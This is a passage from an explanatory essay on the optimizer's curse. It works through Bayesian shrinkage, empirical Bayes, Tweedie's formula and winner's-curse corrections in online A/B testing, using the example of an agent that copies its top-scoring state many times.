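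Uniformity is also more dangerous for crops than for the copying agent's states. The National Research Council points out that a pest in a uniform crop has to overcome only one genetic type, and that dense, continuous planting helps it spread. Each extra field of susceptible maize therefore raised the risk to the fields already planted. With an additive objective and a fixed true value per copy, an extra copy does not make the existing ones any worse. The agent would face the farmers' problem only if copies could harm one another, for instance by spreading a computer virus that exploits a weakness they all have.

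The farmers also had another season. Bruns reports that seed companies gave up the Texas cytoplasm in 1971 and went back to removing tassels. Much of the seed planted that year was still susceptible, and the fungus had survived the winter, but cool, dry weather in July and August limited the disease. Bauer considers the weather the main reason the disease was so much milder that year, and the average yield was the highest on record. An agent that commits all N units at once would have no chance to replace its choice after discovering the flaw.

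## The Bayesian correction and why it works

An agent that cannot replace its choice later has to correct the top-scoring state's estimated value before it commits. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an explanatory post, quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy. The agent treats each score as evidence about a state's value and uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to combine it with what it already believed about states of that kind. It then ranks the candidates by the result.

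### The formula in the normal case

The agent starts from a prior, which is the distribution of true values it assumes before it sees any estimates. Let the prior be a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation τ, and let each estimate V equal μ plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a true value μ, given the estimate, is proportional to how common that value is under the prior times how likely a state with that value is to score V:

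exp(−(μ − μ₀)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²).

Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. The sum is a quadratic in μ, so the product is another bell curve, and its mean and variance follow from the coefficients. In the exponent, μ² has the coefficient −½(1/τ² + 1/σ²) and μ has the coefficient μ₀/τ² + V/σ². A bell curve with mean m and variance s² has −1/(2s²) and m/s² in the same places, so

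1/s² = 1/τ² + 1/σ² and m/s² = μ₀/τ² + V/σ².

Solving for m and s² gives

m = μ₀ + B·(V − μ₀), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and s² = Bσ².

The posterior mean, m, is the expected true value of the state once the agent has combined the prior with the score. It lies between the two, and the factor B sets how close it is to the score. Statisticians call this adjustment toward the prior mean shrinkage. B is close to one when the noise is small compared with the real differences between states, so the agent keeps most of the score, and close to zero when the noise is much larger than those differences, so the agent nearly ignores it.

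In the earlier example with ten candidates, μ₀ was 0 and both τ and σ were 1. Then s is √0.5, or about 0.71, and B is one half, which is why half of a high estimate was real value.

### Why the expected shortfall disappears

Suppose the agent picks the state with the highest posterior mean and forecasts that posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the forecast is right on average. Take one particular list of estimates, V. The list fixes every posterior mean, so it also fixes which state the agent picks. Call that state i*. Many different sets of true values could have produced this list, and the average of μ_i* over all of them, weighted by their probabilities, is m_i* by definition. Therefore

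E[μ_i* − m_i* | V] = m_i* − m_i* = 0.

The same holds for every other list, so the average over all lists is also zero. The proof works for any prior and any noise, including correlated noise and distributions that are not bell curves, provided that the agent's prior and noise model are correct and the agent conditions on everything it has seen.

The raw scores were also unbiased, in the sense that they average out to the true value when that value is held fixed, yet choosing among them produced a shortfall. The posterior mean is instead right on average for a fixed set of scores. Smith and Winkler call the issue one of "proper conditioning", since an agent making a choice knows the scores but not the true values.

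In exchange, the posterior mean is biased in the first sense. With a prior mean of 0 and B equal to one half, a state truly worth 3 scores 3 on average but has an average posterior mean of only 1.5. An agent that shrinks its estimates will therefore tend to undervalue exceptional states. Among states with the same posterior mean, though, the undervaluations and overvaluations cancel out on average.

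Applying the correction a second time would make the forecast too low. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the correction only produces a new batch of estimates, so the agent faces the same problem again. That would be true if the new estimates contained fresh errors that could push a state to the top. But each posterior mean already accounts for the possibility that its score was lucky, and choosing the largest one adds no information that the scores did not contain.

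More surprisingly, the formula doesn't depend on K, so the agent applies the same B whether the winner beat nine rivals or a million. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in 1994, and Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, checked it with a simulation. Each run had ten candidates, and the noise had four times the variance of the true values, so B was 0.2. Senn recorded a randomly chosen candidate in 500 runs and the highest-scoring candidate in another 500. The line that best predicted true value from score had a slope of 0.19 for the random candidates and 0.20 for the winners.

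A longer search still leads to a larger correction, because it produces a higher top score. In the ten-candidate example, shrinkage removes 1.09 from the winner's average score. The best of a million such candidates would score about 6.9, and shrinkage would remove about 3.5. Senn explains that anyone who can state the prior already knows what the whole population of states looks like. The other scores are a few more draws from that population, so they add no information about the winner.

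The formula also shows how large the raw shortfall is when true values vary. For ten candidates, the winner's score exceeds the prior mean by an average of 1.54·√(τ² + σ²), and a fraction 1 − B of that is noise, so the average shortfall is

1.54σ²/√(τ² + σ²).

The bias equals 1.54σ when all the states are equally good, 1.09σ when τ equals σ, and only 0.15σ when τ is ten times σ. This resolves a puzzle that *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises about how a very wide prior could remove the bias when it barely changes the scores. If the true values really are spread that widely, noise seldom determines which state wins, so there is little bias to remove. An agent that assumes a wide spread merely out of ignorance doesn't get this protection.

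### The same winner with a lower forecast

If every estimate has the same noise and every state has the same prior, the formula applies the same increasing function to every score, so their order cannot change. The agent copies the same state it would have copied without the correction, and only its forecast is different.

In the first example, states A, B and C scored 9.1, 11.3 and 6.4, with σ equal to 2. Suppose that states of this kind are worth 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. The shrinkage factor is one half, so the posterior means are 8.05 for state A, 9.15 for state B and 6.7 for state C. State C's posterior mean is higher than its score because the score was below the prior mean. The agent still copies state B a thousand times, but it now expects 9,150 instead of 11,300, and it gets 9,000.

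The forecast is much better, but the total and the regret are the same. The agent could not have worked out from the same three scores that A was better, but it does learn how doubtful its choice is. State B's lead over state A has shrunk from 2.2 to 1.1, and the remaining uncertainty about the difference has a standard deviation of 2, so the agent should put the chance that A is really better at about 29 per cent.

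If the noise in every score is normal with the same known variance, and all the states share a prior, a higher score gives a higher posterior mean whatever the prior's shape. The correction therefore doesn't change which state ranks first. An agent that only wants the largest expected total and has no alternative use for its resources can skip the correction and lose nothing, but the curse is still a problem for anyone who relies on the forecast.

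### When the correction changes the winner

The correction matters more when some estimates are noisier than others. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth 10 each, and the noise in the agent's estimates of them has a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20 each, and the noise in those estimates has a standard deviation of 100. All ten estimates are unbiased.

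The best score among the five good actions averages about 12.3. For a bad action to score below that, its error must be below 32.3, or 0.323 standard deviations, which happens about 63 per cent of the time. All five bad actions score below 12.3 only 0.63⁵ of the time, or a little under 10 per cent, so an agent that takes the highest raw score picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The winning score averages about 99, but the winning action's true value averages about −17. If the actions were states and the agent copied the top-scoring one to all 1,000 of its units, it would expect a total value of about 99,000 and get about −17,000 on average.

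If the agent adopts a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 for all ten actions, the shrinkage factor is 100/104 for the precise estimates and 100/10,100 for the noisy ones.

| Actions | True value | Average of the group's best score | Share of the score kept (B) | Posterior mean for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five with noise of 2 | 10 | 12.3 | 96% | 11.9 |
| Five with noise of 100 | −20 | 96.3 | 1% | 0.95 |

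The ranking reverses. A noisy action would need a score of about 1,200, more than twelve standard deviations above its true value, to beat a posterior mean of 11.9, so in practice the agent will always pick a good action. The prior was the same for both groups, so the agent needed to know only which estimates were noisy, not that the noisy actions were bad.

The agent still overestimates slightly, forecasting about 11.9 and getting 10. This doesn't contradict the proof, which averages over all the sets of true values the prior allows. Yudkowsky's ten actions are only one such set, and not a very typical one under this prior.

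Picking the highest raw score favors options with noisier estimates, and this would matter in a search for the best kind of mind. The agent could probably judge a life much like existing human lives fairly well. It would know far less about how good it is to be a mind unlike any that has existed, so its estimates for such minds would vary more widely. Those minds would then take most of the top places even if they were no better on average.

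Different priors can also reorder the candidates, even when the noise is equal. Suppose two states score 6 and 7, each with σ and τ equal to 1, but the first belongs to a kind that averages 6 and the second to a kind that averages 3. Their posterior means are 6 and 5, so the state with the lower score ranks first.

Choosing by posterior mean delivers, on average, at least as much true value as choosing by raw score, and more if the two methods ever pick states with different posterior means. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves this with the same step as before. Let k be the state with the highest posterior mean and j the state with the highest raw score. For any list of scores, the expected true values of the two states are m_k and m_j, and m_k is at least as large as m_j because k has the highest posterior mean.

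### High scores as a sign of unreliability

In Yudkowsky's example the agent knows which estimates are noisy. If it doesn't, the score is also evidence about its own reliability. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes such a model, which Liu published with Jerker Denrell in 2012. Each agent's performance depends on its merit, which varies relatively little between agents, and on how strongly early success feeds later success, which varies a lot. The very top performers tend to be those with the strongest feedback, whose early luck compounded. The performers just below them have the highest expected merit.

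A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Players compete over 50 rounds. Each player's skill is their chance of winning a round, and skills are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7. For half of the players, every round is independent. For the other half, the first round depends on skill and each later round repeats its result. A player who wins all 50 rounds almost certainly belongs to the second group, so the perfect record is only as much evidence of skill as one win, and the player's expected skill is only 0.53. A player who wins 35 rounds must belong to the first group and has an expected skill of about 0.65.

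Liu and Tsay support the idea with an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached places 22 to 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Music charts are a favourable case for the theory because popular acts tend to become more popular, and scores for possible minds need not reinforce themselves in that way.

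The copying agent can have the same problem even without snowballing. Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in half of the estimates and 3 in the other half, and the agent cannot tell which are which. For each score, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the estimate is one of the precise ones. The posterior mean is the average of the score shrunk for each noise level, weighted by the chance of that noise level.

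| Score | Chance that the estimate is precise | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 41% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.43 |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.50 |

A score of 4 gives a lower posterior mean than a score of 2. Precise estimates almost never reach 4, so a score that high probably came from a noisy estimate and is weak evidence of a high true value. Above 4 the posterior mean rises slowly again, but it doesn't return to its level at 2 until the score is nearly 8. An agent choosing between candidates that scored 2 and 4 should therefore copy the one that scored 2. The correction changes the ranking even though the agent assigns every candidate the same prior and the same mixture of possible noise. To preserve the ranking, the noise must also have a suitable shape, such as a single bell curve.

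Repeated selection can cause a related problem. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens study agents whose performance in each period is skill plus noise. They show that the survivors' average skill may rise at first but eventually fall as selection continues.

### Learning the prior from the candidates

So far the agent has known the average value of states in advance. Smith and Winkler also proposed a hierarchical version, in which the agent is unsure of the prior mean and learns it from the estimates. Suppose its belief about μ₀ is itself a bell curve, with mean a and standard deviation ω. The average of the K estimates, V̄, is a noisy measurement of μ₀ with variance (τ² + σ²)/K. The shrinkage formula therefore applies a second time, one level up:

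revised μ₀ = a + C·(V̄ − a), where C = ω²/(ω² + (τ² + σ²)/K).

The agent then shrinks each score towards the revised μ₀ by the same factor B. When there are many candidates, or little prior knowledge of μ₀, C is close to one and the scores shrink towards their own average.

Suppose that τ and σ are both 1, and that ten candidates have an average score of 5 and a top score of 7.2. An agent that kept its prior mean μ₀ fixed at 0 would forecast 3.6 for the winner. An agent that started with a guess of 0 for μ₀, with a standard deviation of 5, would revise μ₀ to almost 5 and forecast about 6.1. Both agents would copy the same state if the noise were equal across candidates.

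Learning the mean also creates a small error that all the states share. If the agent knew nothing about μ₀ beforehand, its estimate of μ₀ from ten scores has a variance of 0.2. Each posterior mean gives half its weight to that estimate, which adds 0.05 to the existing variance of 0.5. The errors for any two states therefore have a correlation of about 0.09, which is too small to change the earlier comparison of copying and splitting much.

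An agent can learn the spread of true values in a similar way. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* offered a puzzle in which ten boxes contain gold coins. One is accurately labelled 50. The other nine are labelled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Each of these nine labels has an error equal to the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the error has a variance of 66.5. All nine boxes held 45 coins, including the one labelled 60, which looks like the best choice.

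Noise alone cannot justify preferring the exact box, marked 50. If boxes held 50 coins on average, shrinkage would bring the 60 down towards 50 but never below it. But the nine labels give a lower estimate of that average, 48.6. Their variance is 71.5, barely more than noise alone would produce, so the estimated variance of the true contents is only about 5 and B is about 0.07. If the noise is treated as normal, the expected contents of the box marked 60 are about 49.4 coins, so the exact box is the better choice.

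The margin is small, and it depends on treating the nine noisy boxes as a separate group. If the agent uses the same data and spread but includes the exact box in the group, the estimated average rises to 49.4 and the box marked 60 comes out at 50.2, which is enough for it to win.

Senn found a similar dependence in a model of drug screening, where chemists test a family of related compounds. In the equivalent model for the present setting, the prior mean is 0, the total variance of true values is 1, the noise variance is 0.5, the winner scores 3 and its rivals average 1. If the candidates are not grouped into families, the winner's posterior mean is 2. Now suppose that true values vary both between and within families, with the same total variance, and that all the candidates belong to one family.

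With 100 candidates, the winner's posterior mean falls to about 1.0 if members of a family never differ in value, because its lead over its rivals must then be noise. If three quarters of the variance lies within families, the posterior mean is about 2.2, higher than if the agent had ignored the rivals. Their average of 1 suggests that this family is better than most, and members differ enough for the winner's lead to be largely real. If the variance is split evenly within and between families, the two effects cancel and the posterior mean is 2. An agent that searches only one family of designs can't learn how much families differ from one another, so it needs that figure beforehand. Analysts with large collections of past experiments can estimate such quantities from them.

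The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues also applied a hierarchical model to this problem, independently of Smith and Winkler, in a 2007 paper. Their paper considered many choices between two options each, whereas Smith and Winkler considered one choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty. In a July 2026 blog post, Gelman noted that his paper had been cited three times in almost twenty years, and he judged Smith and Winkler's the better of the two because it made a stronger case that the problem matters.

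*Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (Rogard, Gelman and Lu, 2005), an earlier version of that paper, uses the example of two methods for teaching mathematics. Each school district will adopt whichever method works better there, and planners want to forecast the national average score. If they average the higher of the two estimates from every district, the forecast is too high for the same reason that the estimates for a portfolio of selected projects are too high.

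The hierarchical model treats the districts as draws from a common population, so it shrinks each district's estimate for a method towards the average for that method. The shrinkage is stronger when the true differences between districts are smaller. In simulations with 20 districts and three observations of each method per district, the Bayesian forecast was no more biased than the simple one. A second correction, which estimates the bias by simulating new data and then subtracts it, had about the same bias as the Bayesian forecast.

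The forecast in the schools example has a different target from the copying agent's. Rogard and colleagues estimate the expected value of the better method in each district, which is what the planners would get if they always identified that method. An agent that may pick the wrong option will get less, and the difference is its regret. If the agent in the ten-candidate example forecast the value of the truly best state, the state it chose would still fall short of the forecast by about 450 on average.

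## Corrections used where the winner is given to everyone

Companies that run websites and apps often make the copying agent's decision on a small scale. In an online experiment, or A/B test, a company shows a new version of a product to one random sample of users and the current version to another. If the new version does well enough by comparison, the company launches it to everyone. Large platforms run thousands of these experiments at once.

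Each version is a state, and N is the number of users who will get it. The true value μ is the version's real gain per user over the current version, and the estimate V is the gain measured in the sample. As with any copied state, a larger audience doesn't average out the error from a lucky sample. Researchers can check how well a correction works because the company, unlike an agent choosing among possible minds, can repeat an experiment and look back at many similar ones.

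### Why the reported gains add up to too much

Companies often add up the measured gains of everything a team has launched and use the total to decide which teams get more resources. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen's *Winner's Curse* (2018) examined how counting only the significant experiments inflates this total, and proposed a correction.

Suppose the company launches a version whenever V exceeds a threshold k, and V has normal noise with standard deviation σ. The error V − μ enters the total only if the version launches. Its average contribution is therefore

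E[(V − μ) if V > k, otherwise 0] = σ·φ((k − μ)/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. That height is always positive, so every version the company tests adds to the overstatement on average, whether the version is good or bad. Running more experiments doesn't help, and *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that the bias persists even with infinitely many.

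Suppose a company tests 1,000 versions that have no effect and launches those that score above 1.96σ, a common threshold for statistical significance. About 25 will pass, with an average measured gain of 2.34σ. The company will report a total gain of about 58σ per user, though the real total is zero. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, V ± 1.96σ, excludes the true effect of zero for all 25.

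The overstatement is smaller for versions with larger true gains. Among versions that pass the threshold, the measured gain is too high by 1.49σ on average if the true gain is 1σ, but by only 0.05σ if it is 4σ. *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (Kessler, 2024), a paper from Amazon, builds on Lee and Shen's proof to show that the bias falls steadily as an experiment's power rises. Power is the chance that the experiment will detect a real effect.

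The formula suggests a correction, but it contains the unknown μ. One can replace μ with the observed V, add up the results for all the experiments and subtract the sum from the reported total. Lee and Shen used plug-in estimates of this kind. The substitution is not very accurate for a single experiment. With a threshold of 1.96σ, it deducts 0.11σ on average for a version with no effect, when the right amount is 0.06σ. For a version whose true gain equals the threshold, it deducts 0.28σ instead of 0.40σ. These errors partly cancel across a mixed collection of experiments, so the method suits totals better than individual launches.

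A reader of Andrew Gelman's blog doubted that the correction was very effective after seeing Shen's account of it for Airbnb. In *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the “winner’s curse” arising from selection*, Gelman recommended fitting a multilevel model instead, the approach he had used for the schools example.

### Fitting the prior to past experiments

A company with hundreds of past experiments can estimate the prior from them and then apply the shrinkage formula. Statisticians call this empirical Bayes. An early version is the estimator that Willard James and Charles Stein published in 1961. For K estimates with the same noise σ, and true values that average about zero, it replaces each V_i with

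V_i × (1 − (K − 2)σ²/ΣV_i²).

The expression in brackets estimates the shrinkage factor B. If the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, each squared score averages τ² + σ², and the fraction (K − 2)σ²/ΣV_i² averages exactly σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 1 − B. We can therefore estimate B without knowing τ. If 50 experiments with σ = 1 have squared scores that sum to 100, the estimate of B is 1 − 48/100, or 0.52.

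James and Stein proved that, for three or more estimates, this rule has a smaller total squared error on average than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. But the guarantee applies to the total error across the list, and the copying agent cares about only one item. Suppose 49 versions are worthless and one is worth 10, with σ = 1. The squared scores add up to about 150, so the rule shrinks each score to about 68 per cent of its size, and the estimate for the best version is only 6.8. The total squared error still falls from 50 to about 34, because the improvement in the other 49 estimates outweighs this error.

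Tweedie's formula avoids this problem by allowing a prior of any shape. Let f(V) be the density of scores across all candidates, good and bad together. Then

E[μ | V] = V + σ²·f′(V)/f(V).

The derivation of the formula starts by expressing f(V) as the average, over the prior, of the bell curve centred on each μ. Differentiating that bell curve with respect to V multiplies it by (μ − V)/σ². The slope f′(V) is therefore f(V) times the average of (μ − V)/σ² among the candidates that score V, and rearranging gives the formula. Where high scores are rarer than slightly lower ones, f slopes downwards and the correction is negative.

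If f is a single bell curve, the formula gives ordinary shrinkage. But in the example with 50 versions, f has a large hump at 0 and a small one at 10. A score of 10 is at the top of the small hump, where the slope is zero, so the formula doesn't change it. A score of 2.2, about what the luckiest worthless version would get, is on the side of the large hump, and the formula reduces it to almost 0.

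Tweedie's formula is named after Maurice Tweedie, whom Herbert Robbins credited with it in 1956, but according to *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) it had already appeared in 1926, in work by Dyson. Bradley Efron proposed it as a remedy for selection bias in 2011. Du and Hu (2019) explain in *An Empirical Bayes Method for Chi-Squared Data* that the formula is attractive because one can estimate f and its slope directly from the scores without specifying a prior. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) credits Efron with showing that the correction works well for thousands of estimates at once.

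*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* points out that Efron's method assumes independent estimates. The form above also requires normal noise of known size. A more practical difficulty is that the slope must be estimated at the far end of the distribution, where there are the fewest scores. With only one score near 10, an analyst can't tell a small second hump from a freak result.

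Kessler used the simpler normal prior on Amazon's experiments from 2023. The corrected total for the launched features was 41 per cent of the reported total. The correction also reversed the order of two product groups. The first group's reported gain was 3.0 per cent of the company's total and the second's was 2.6 per cent, but the first group's corrected gain was only about half the second's. If the correction is right, setting budgets by the reported totals would have favoured the wrong group.

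Amazon's data can't show whether the Bayesian total is accurate, because nobody observed the real total. Kessler therefore tested the method on simulated experiments with the same noise levels as Amazon's. The Bayesian total was nearly unbiased when the prior was correct. It was also less biased than the raw total in almost every other case, including when the prior's tails were too thin. The exception was when the prior's standard deviation was less than half the true one, where shrinkage made the bias worse.

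### Hybrid shrinkage at Meta

Shrinking every score by the same factor undervalues a rare large success. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, proposed a compromise in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, and Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) expanded the work under the same title. Their method estimates one prior variance, τ², from past experiments, then multiplies it by a factor λ_i specific to each experiment. With a prior mean of zero and their default settings,

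λ_i = (V_i² + τ²)/4τ².

The prior variance for experiment i becomes (V_i² + τ²)/4, which then goes into the usual shrinkage formula. A high score therefore has a wider prior and shrinks by a smaller fraction. The table compares this with ordinary shrinkage when σ and τ are both 1.

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
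| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

In simulations with a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased and no other method did better. When the true effects had heavy tails, it could do worse than no correction, while the hybrid method beat the raw scores throughout. Mudd and colleagues also simulated launches that depended on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, when the analysis covered only one. As the two became more correlated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the estimates too much. The hybrid estimates were less biased, though their mean squared error was still larger.

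The best evidence comes from 167 real experiments that Meta repeated on new samples. The average gap between the first estimate and the second result was 1.280 (in thousandths) for raw scores, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage, which reduced the raw gap by about a fifth. The second results are also noisy, so even a perfect forecast would not have matched them exactly. Mudd and colleagues found that the raw 90 per cent intervals covered 92 per cent of cases. Strong selection should have pushed coverage below 90 per cent, so this set may not have had a severe winner's curse to correct.

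The copying agent should be wary of the hybrid rule. The rule never subtracts more than 2σ²/√(τ² + 4σ²) from a score, which is at most σ. That is reasonable for a company whose largest results are often real, because it leaves the scores of real breakthroughs mostly intact. But in a very wide search, it also leaves the largest lucky errors mostly intact. The best of a million equally good states scores about 4.9σ too high, and the rule would remove only about 0.7σ of that.

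### Resampling and fresh data

The bootstrap estimates the bias by repeating the selection on resampled data. The analyst draws a new sample of users, with replacement, from the users in the experiment and recomputes every version's score. The analyst then picks the new winner and records how far its new score exceeds its score in the original data. The average excess over a few hundred repetitions estimates the bias, and the analyst subtracts it from the original winner's score. Xu, Thomadsen and Zhang, in *The Winner’s Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, argue that the curse arises whatever procedure produced the estimates, and they use a correction of this type.

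The bootstrap needs no prior and no past experiments, but it corrects too little when the versions are close. It uses the original scores as the true values when it generates imitation data, and these scores are more spread out than the real true values because they already contain noise. If all the versions are equally good, the original scores have a standard deviation of σ and resampling adds fresh noise of the same size, so the new scores have a standard deviation of √2·σ. On average, half of the new winner's lead is fresh noise, and the bootstrap therefore removes only 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of the real shortfall.

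Larger experiments don't fix this, because noise still decides the winner when there is an exact tie. Analysts can draw smaller resamples or treat close scores as ties, but both methods require choosing a setting. Berman and colleagues found that results depended heavily on that setting and that very small resamples overcorrected. *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) tested a version of the bootstrap that simulates new data from a fitted model. It performed slightly worse than empirical Bayes but could handle problems where the Bayesian calculation was intractable.

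The most direct correction is to measure the winner again on new users. The new errors had no influence on which version won, so they average zero. If new users aren't available, the analyst can split the existing sample, choose the winner with one half, and measure it with the other. Cross-fitting repeats this with the halves swapped and averages the two results.

Splitting the sample this way makes the choice worse. Suppose two versions differ by 0.2 standard deviations of individual users' outcomes, and 50 users see each. An agent that chooses with all the data picks the worse version 16 per cent of the time. With half the data, it does so 24 per cent of the time, and its expected regret rises by half. The agent gets a better forecast in return, but copying its choice N times multiplies the added regret by N. It can avoid this loss by choosing with all its data and then measuring the winner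 again.

### Different targets for different decisions

Berman and colleagues compared these methods and found that the best one depended on which of three quantities the decision maker wanted to know. The first is the whole shortfall, which they call the selected winner's curse. The other two are the parts they divide it into, which are regret and the overestimate relative to the best option, which they call the global winner's curse.

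Someone who will launch one version and wants to know what it will deliver needs an estimate free of the selected curse. The global curse matters more to someone who keeps experimenting and wants to know how good the best available version is. Unless the choice is always correct, these two people need different estimates, because an estimate that is right on average for the chosen version is too low for the best version by exactly the expected regret.

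The main simulations had two versions and between 20 and 100 participants, with 20,000 runs for each setting. The gap between the versions is measured in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

| True gap | Recommended for the chosen version's value | Recommended for the best version's value | Recommended for low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Any method |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Highest raw score |
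| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | Highest raw score |

Cross-fitting estimates the chosen version's value well because it uses separate data to choose the version and to measure it. However, its estimate is too low for the value of the best version. The bootstrap estimates that value better because it can target the global curse directly. When the gap between versions is large, the better version nearly always wins and its raw score has little bias, so a correction mainly adds noise.

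That extra noise can change decisions. Suppose a company will replace a well-tested product only if it is confident that a challenger is better. Removing the bias from the challenger's estimate also widens its confidence interval, so the company may reject a real improvement. Berman and colleagues propose a method for computing intervals based on empirical likelihood, which first tests whether the versions are nearly tied and adjusts the interval's width accordingly. It was less sensitive to its settings than the bootstrap.

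They also ran simulations designed to resemble experiments on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, with two to ten versions and 5,700 users, where 82 per cent of versions had no effect. Cross-fitting had the least bias when there were few versions, and shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew. Their shrinkage method had to estimate the prior from the handful of versions in the experiment, so it is weaker than one fitted to hundreds of past results.

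Picking the highest raw score had the lowest regret for every number of versions. This fits the earlier result that shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when the estimates are equally noisy. Regret is the only one of the three that changes the total the copying agent gets.

### Eight launches in a row

Some companies launch a winner, test new versions against it and launch the next winner, so their overestimates compound. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe this process for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A team of AI agents studied past conversations and proposed changes to the chatbot's standing instructions. In each of eight cycles, the company tested one to three proposals against the current instructions for about 48 hours. It rejected proposals that did worse on safety or flattery, then gave all users the one with the largest measured gain in next-day retention, the share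 of users who return the following day.

Seven cycles produced a winner, and compounding their measured gains gives an improvement of 29.4 per cent. To correct this estimate, Zhu and colleagues fitted a normal prior to all 19 proposals, including those that lost. The proposals' true effects had an estimated mean of 1.02 per cent and a standard deviation of 1.88 per cent, while the noise in a typical test was 3.05 per cent. Most of the variation in the measured effects was therefore noise, and the corrected improvement is 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7 per cent.

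Shrinkage affected the noisiest tests most. The first cycle's gain fell from 5.9 to 1.6 per cent, while the fifth cycle's gain, which was measured more precisely, fell from 5.1 to 2.6. As a check, the researchers simulated the selection process in each cycle, measured the average overestimate and subtracted it. This gave 11.1 per cent. Both methods use the same fitted prior, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

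If that prior's mean were 0 instead of 1.02 per cent, with the same spread, the corrected gain would be about 7.6 per cent. So more than two fifths of the corrected gain comes from assuming that an average proposal helps a little. That assumption rests on 19 noisy tests, and the published interval leaves out the uncertainty in it.

The company kept no group of users on the original instructions, so nobody measured the combined effect directly. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7 per cent over the same period, which is close to the corrected figure. But other parts of the app also changed, so the researchers don't treat the match as confirmation.

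### Errors that fresh data would repeat

Meta's repeated experiments are direct evidence that a decision maker can improve its forecast for a winner before giving that winner to everyone. But Meta's case was easy because it was testing changes to its own products and could learn from many earlier changes of the same kind how large such effects usually are. An agent choosing the best kind of mind might have many candidates but no earlier choices whose results it could check. It could still estimate the spread of true values from the scores themselves, as in the coin-box puzzle, if it knew how noisy the scores were.

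Online experiments provide that figure with almost no extra work. The noise in V comes mostly from which users happened to be in the sample, so the variation between users shows how large it is. That variation doesn't reveal errors in a theory of welfare. Even the chatbot study has a gap of this kind, because it used retention, an acknowledged proxy for the benefit to users, on the grounds that it was easy to measure. Shrinkage can correct an exaggerated gain in retention, but it can't show whether people who return the next day are better off.

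Measuring the winner again has the same limit. Suppose ten states are equally good, and each score contains two independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, one from sampling and one from the theory of welfare used to interpret the measurements. The winner's score is too high by about 2.18 on average, and half of that comes from each source. A fresh measurement removes the sampling half, so the new score is about 1.09 too high on average. Further measurements under the same theory would be too high by the same amount on average, and the agent could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

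## When the prior or the noise model is wrong

An agent could in principle allow for a faulty theory of welfare by counting the theory's likely errors as part of σ. The proof that the shortfall averages zero assumes that the agent has done this correctly and that its prior is right. A posterior mean averages over the true values the agent thinks possible, but what the agent gets depends on the true values that actually occur. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the two match only if both sets of values come from the same distribution.

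### A prior that is too wide

In the earlier example, the agent has 1,000 units and ten candidates, and τ and σ are both 1. The right shrinkage factor is 0.5, so the agent should forecast 1,090, which is what it gets on average. If it wrongly believes that τ is 2, it computes B = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The winner's score still averages 2.18, so the corrected forecast is about 1,740. The copies still deliver 1,090 on average, so a shortfall of about 650 remains.

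A prior that is too narrow makes the forecast too low instead. An agent that believes τ is 0.5 uses a factor of 0.2, forecasts about 440 and gets 650 more than that. The agent copies the same state in each case, so the wrong prior affects only the forecast.

If B′ is the factor the agent uses and B is the right one, the forecast is too high by (B′ − B) times the distance between the winner's score and the prior mean. The right factor doesn't depend on the number of candidates, but this error does, because longer searches produce higher top scores. The best of a million candidates scores about 6.9, and an agent that uses a factor of 0.8 instead of 0.5 overestimates its value by about 2.1 per unit, compared with 0.65 for the best of ten. According to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, the prior is likely to be too wide more often than too narrow, because ignorance makes people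 spread their beliefs out.

Underestimating the noise has a similar effect, because B depends only on the ratio of τ to σ. An agent that has τ right but believes σ is 0.5 also gets a factor of 0.8. It is overconfident too, because it estimates its remaining uncertainty about each state as 0.45 when it should be 0.71.

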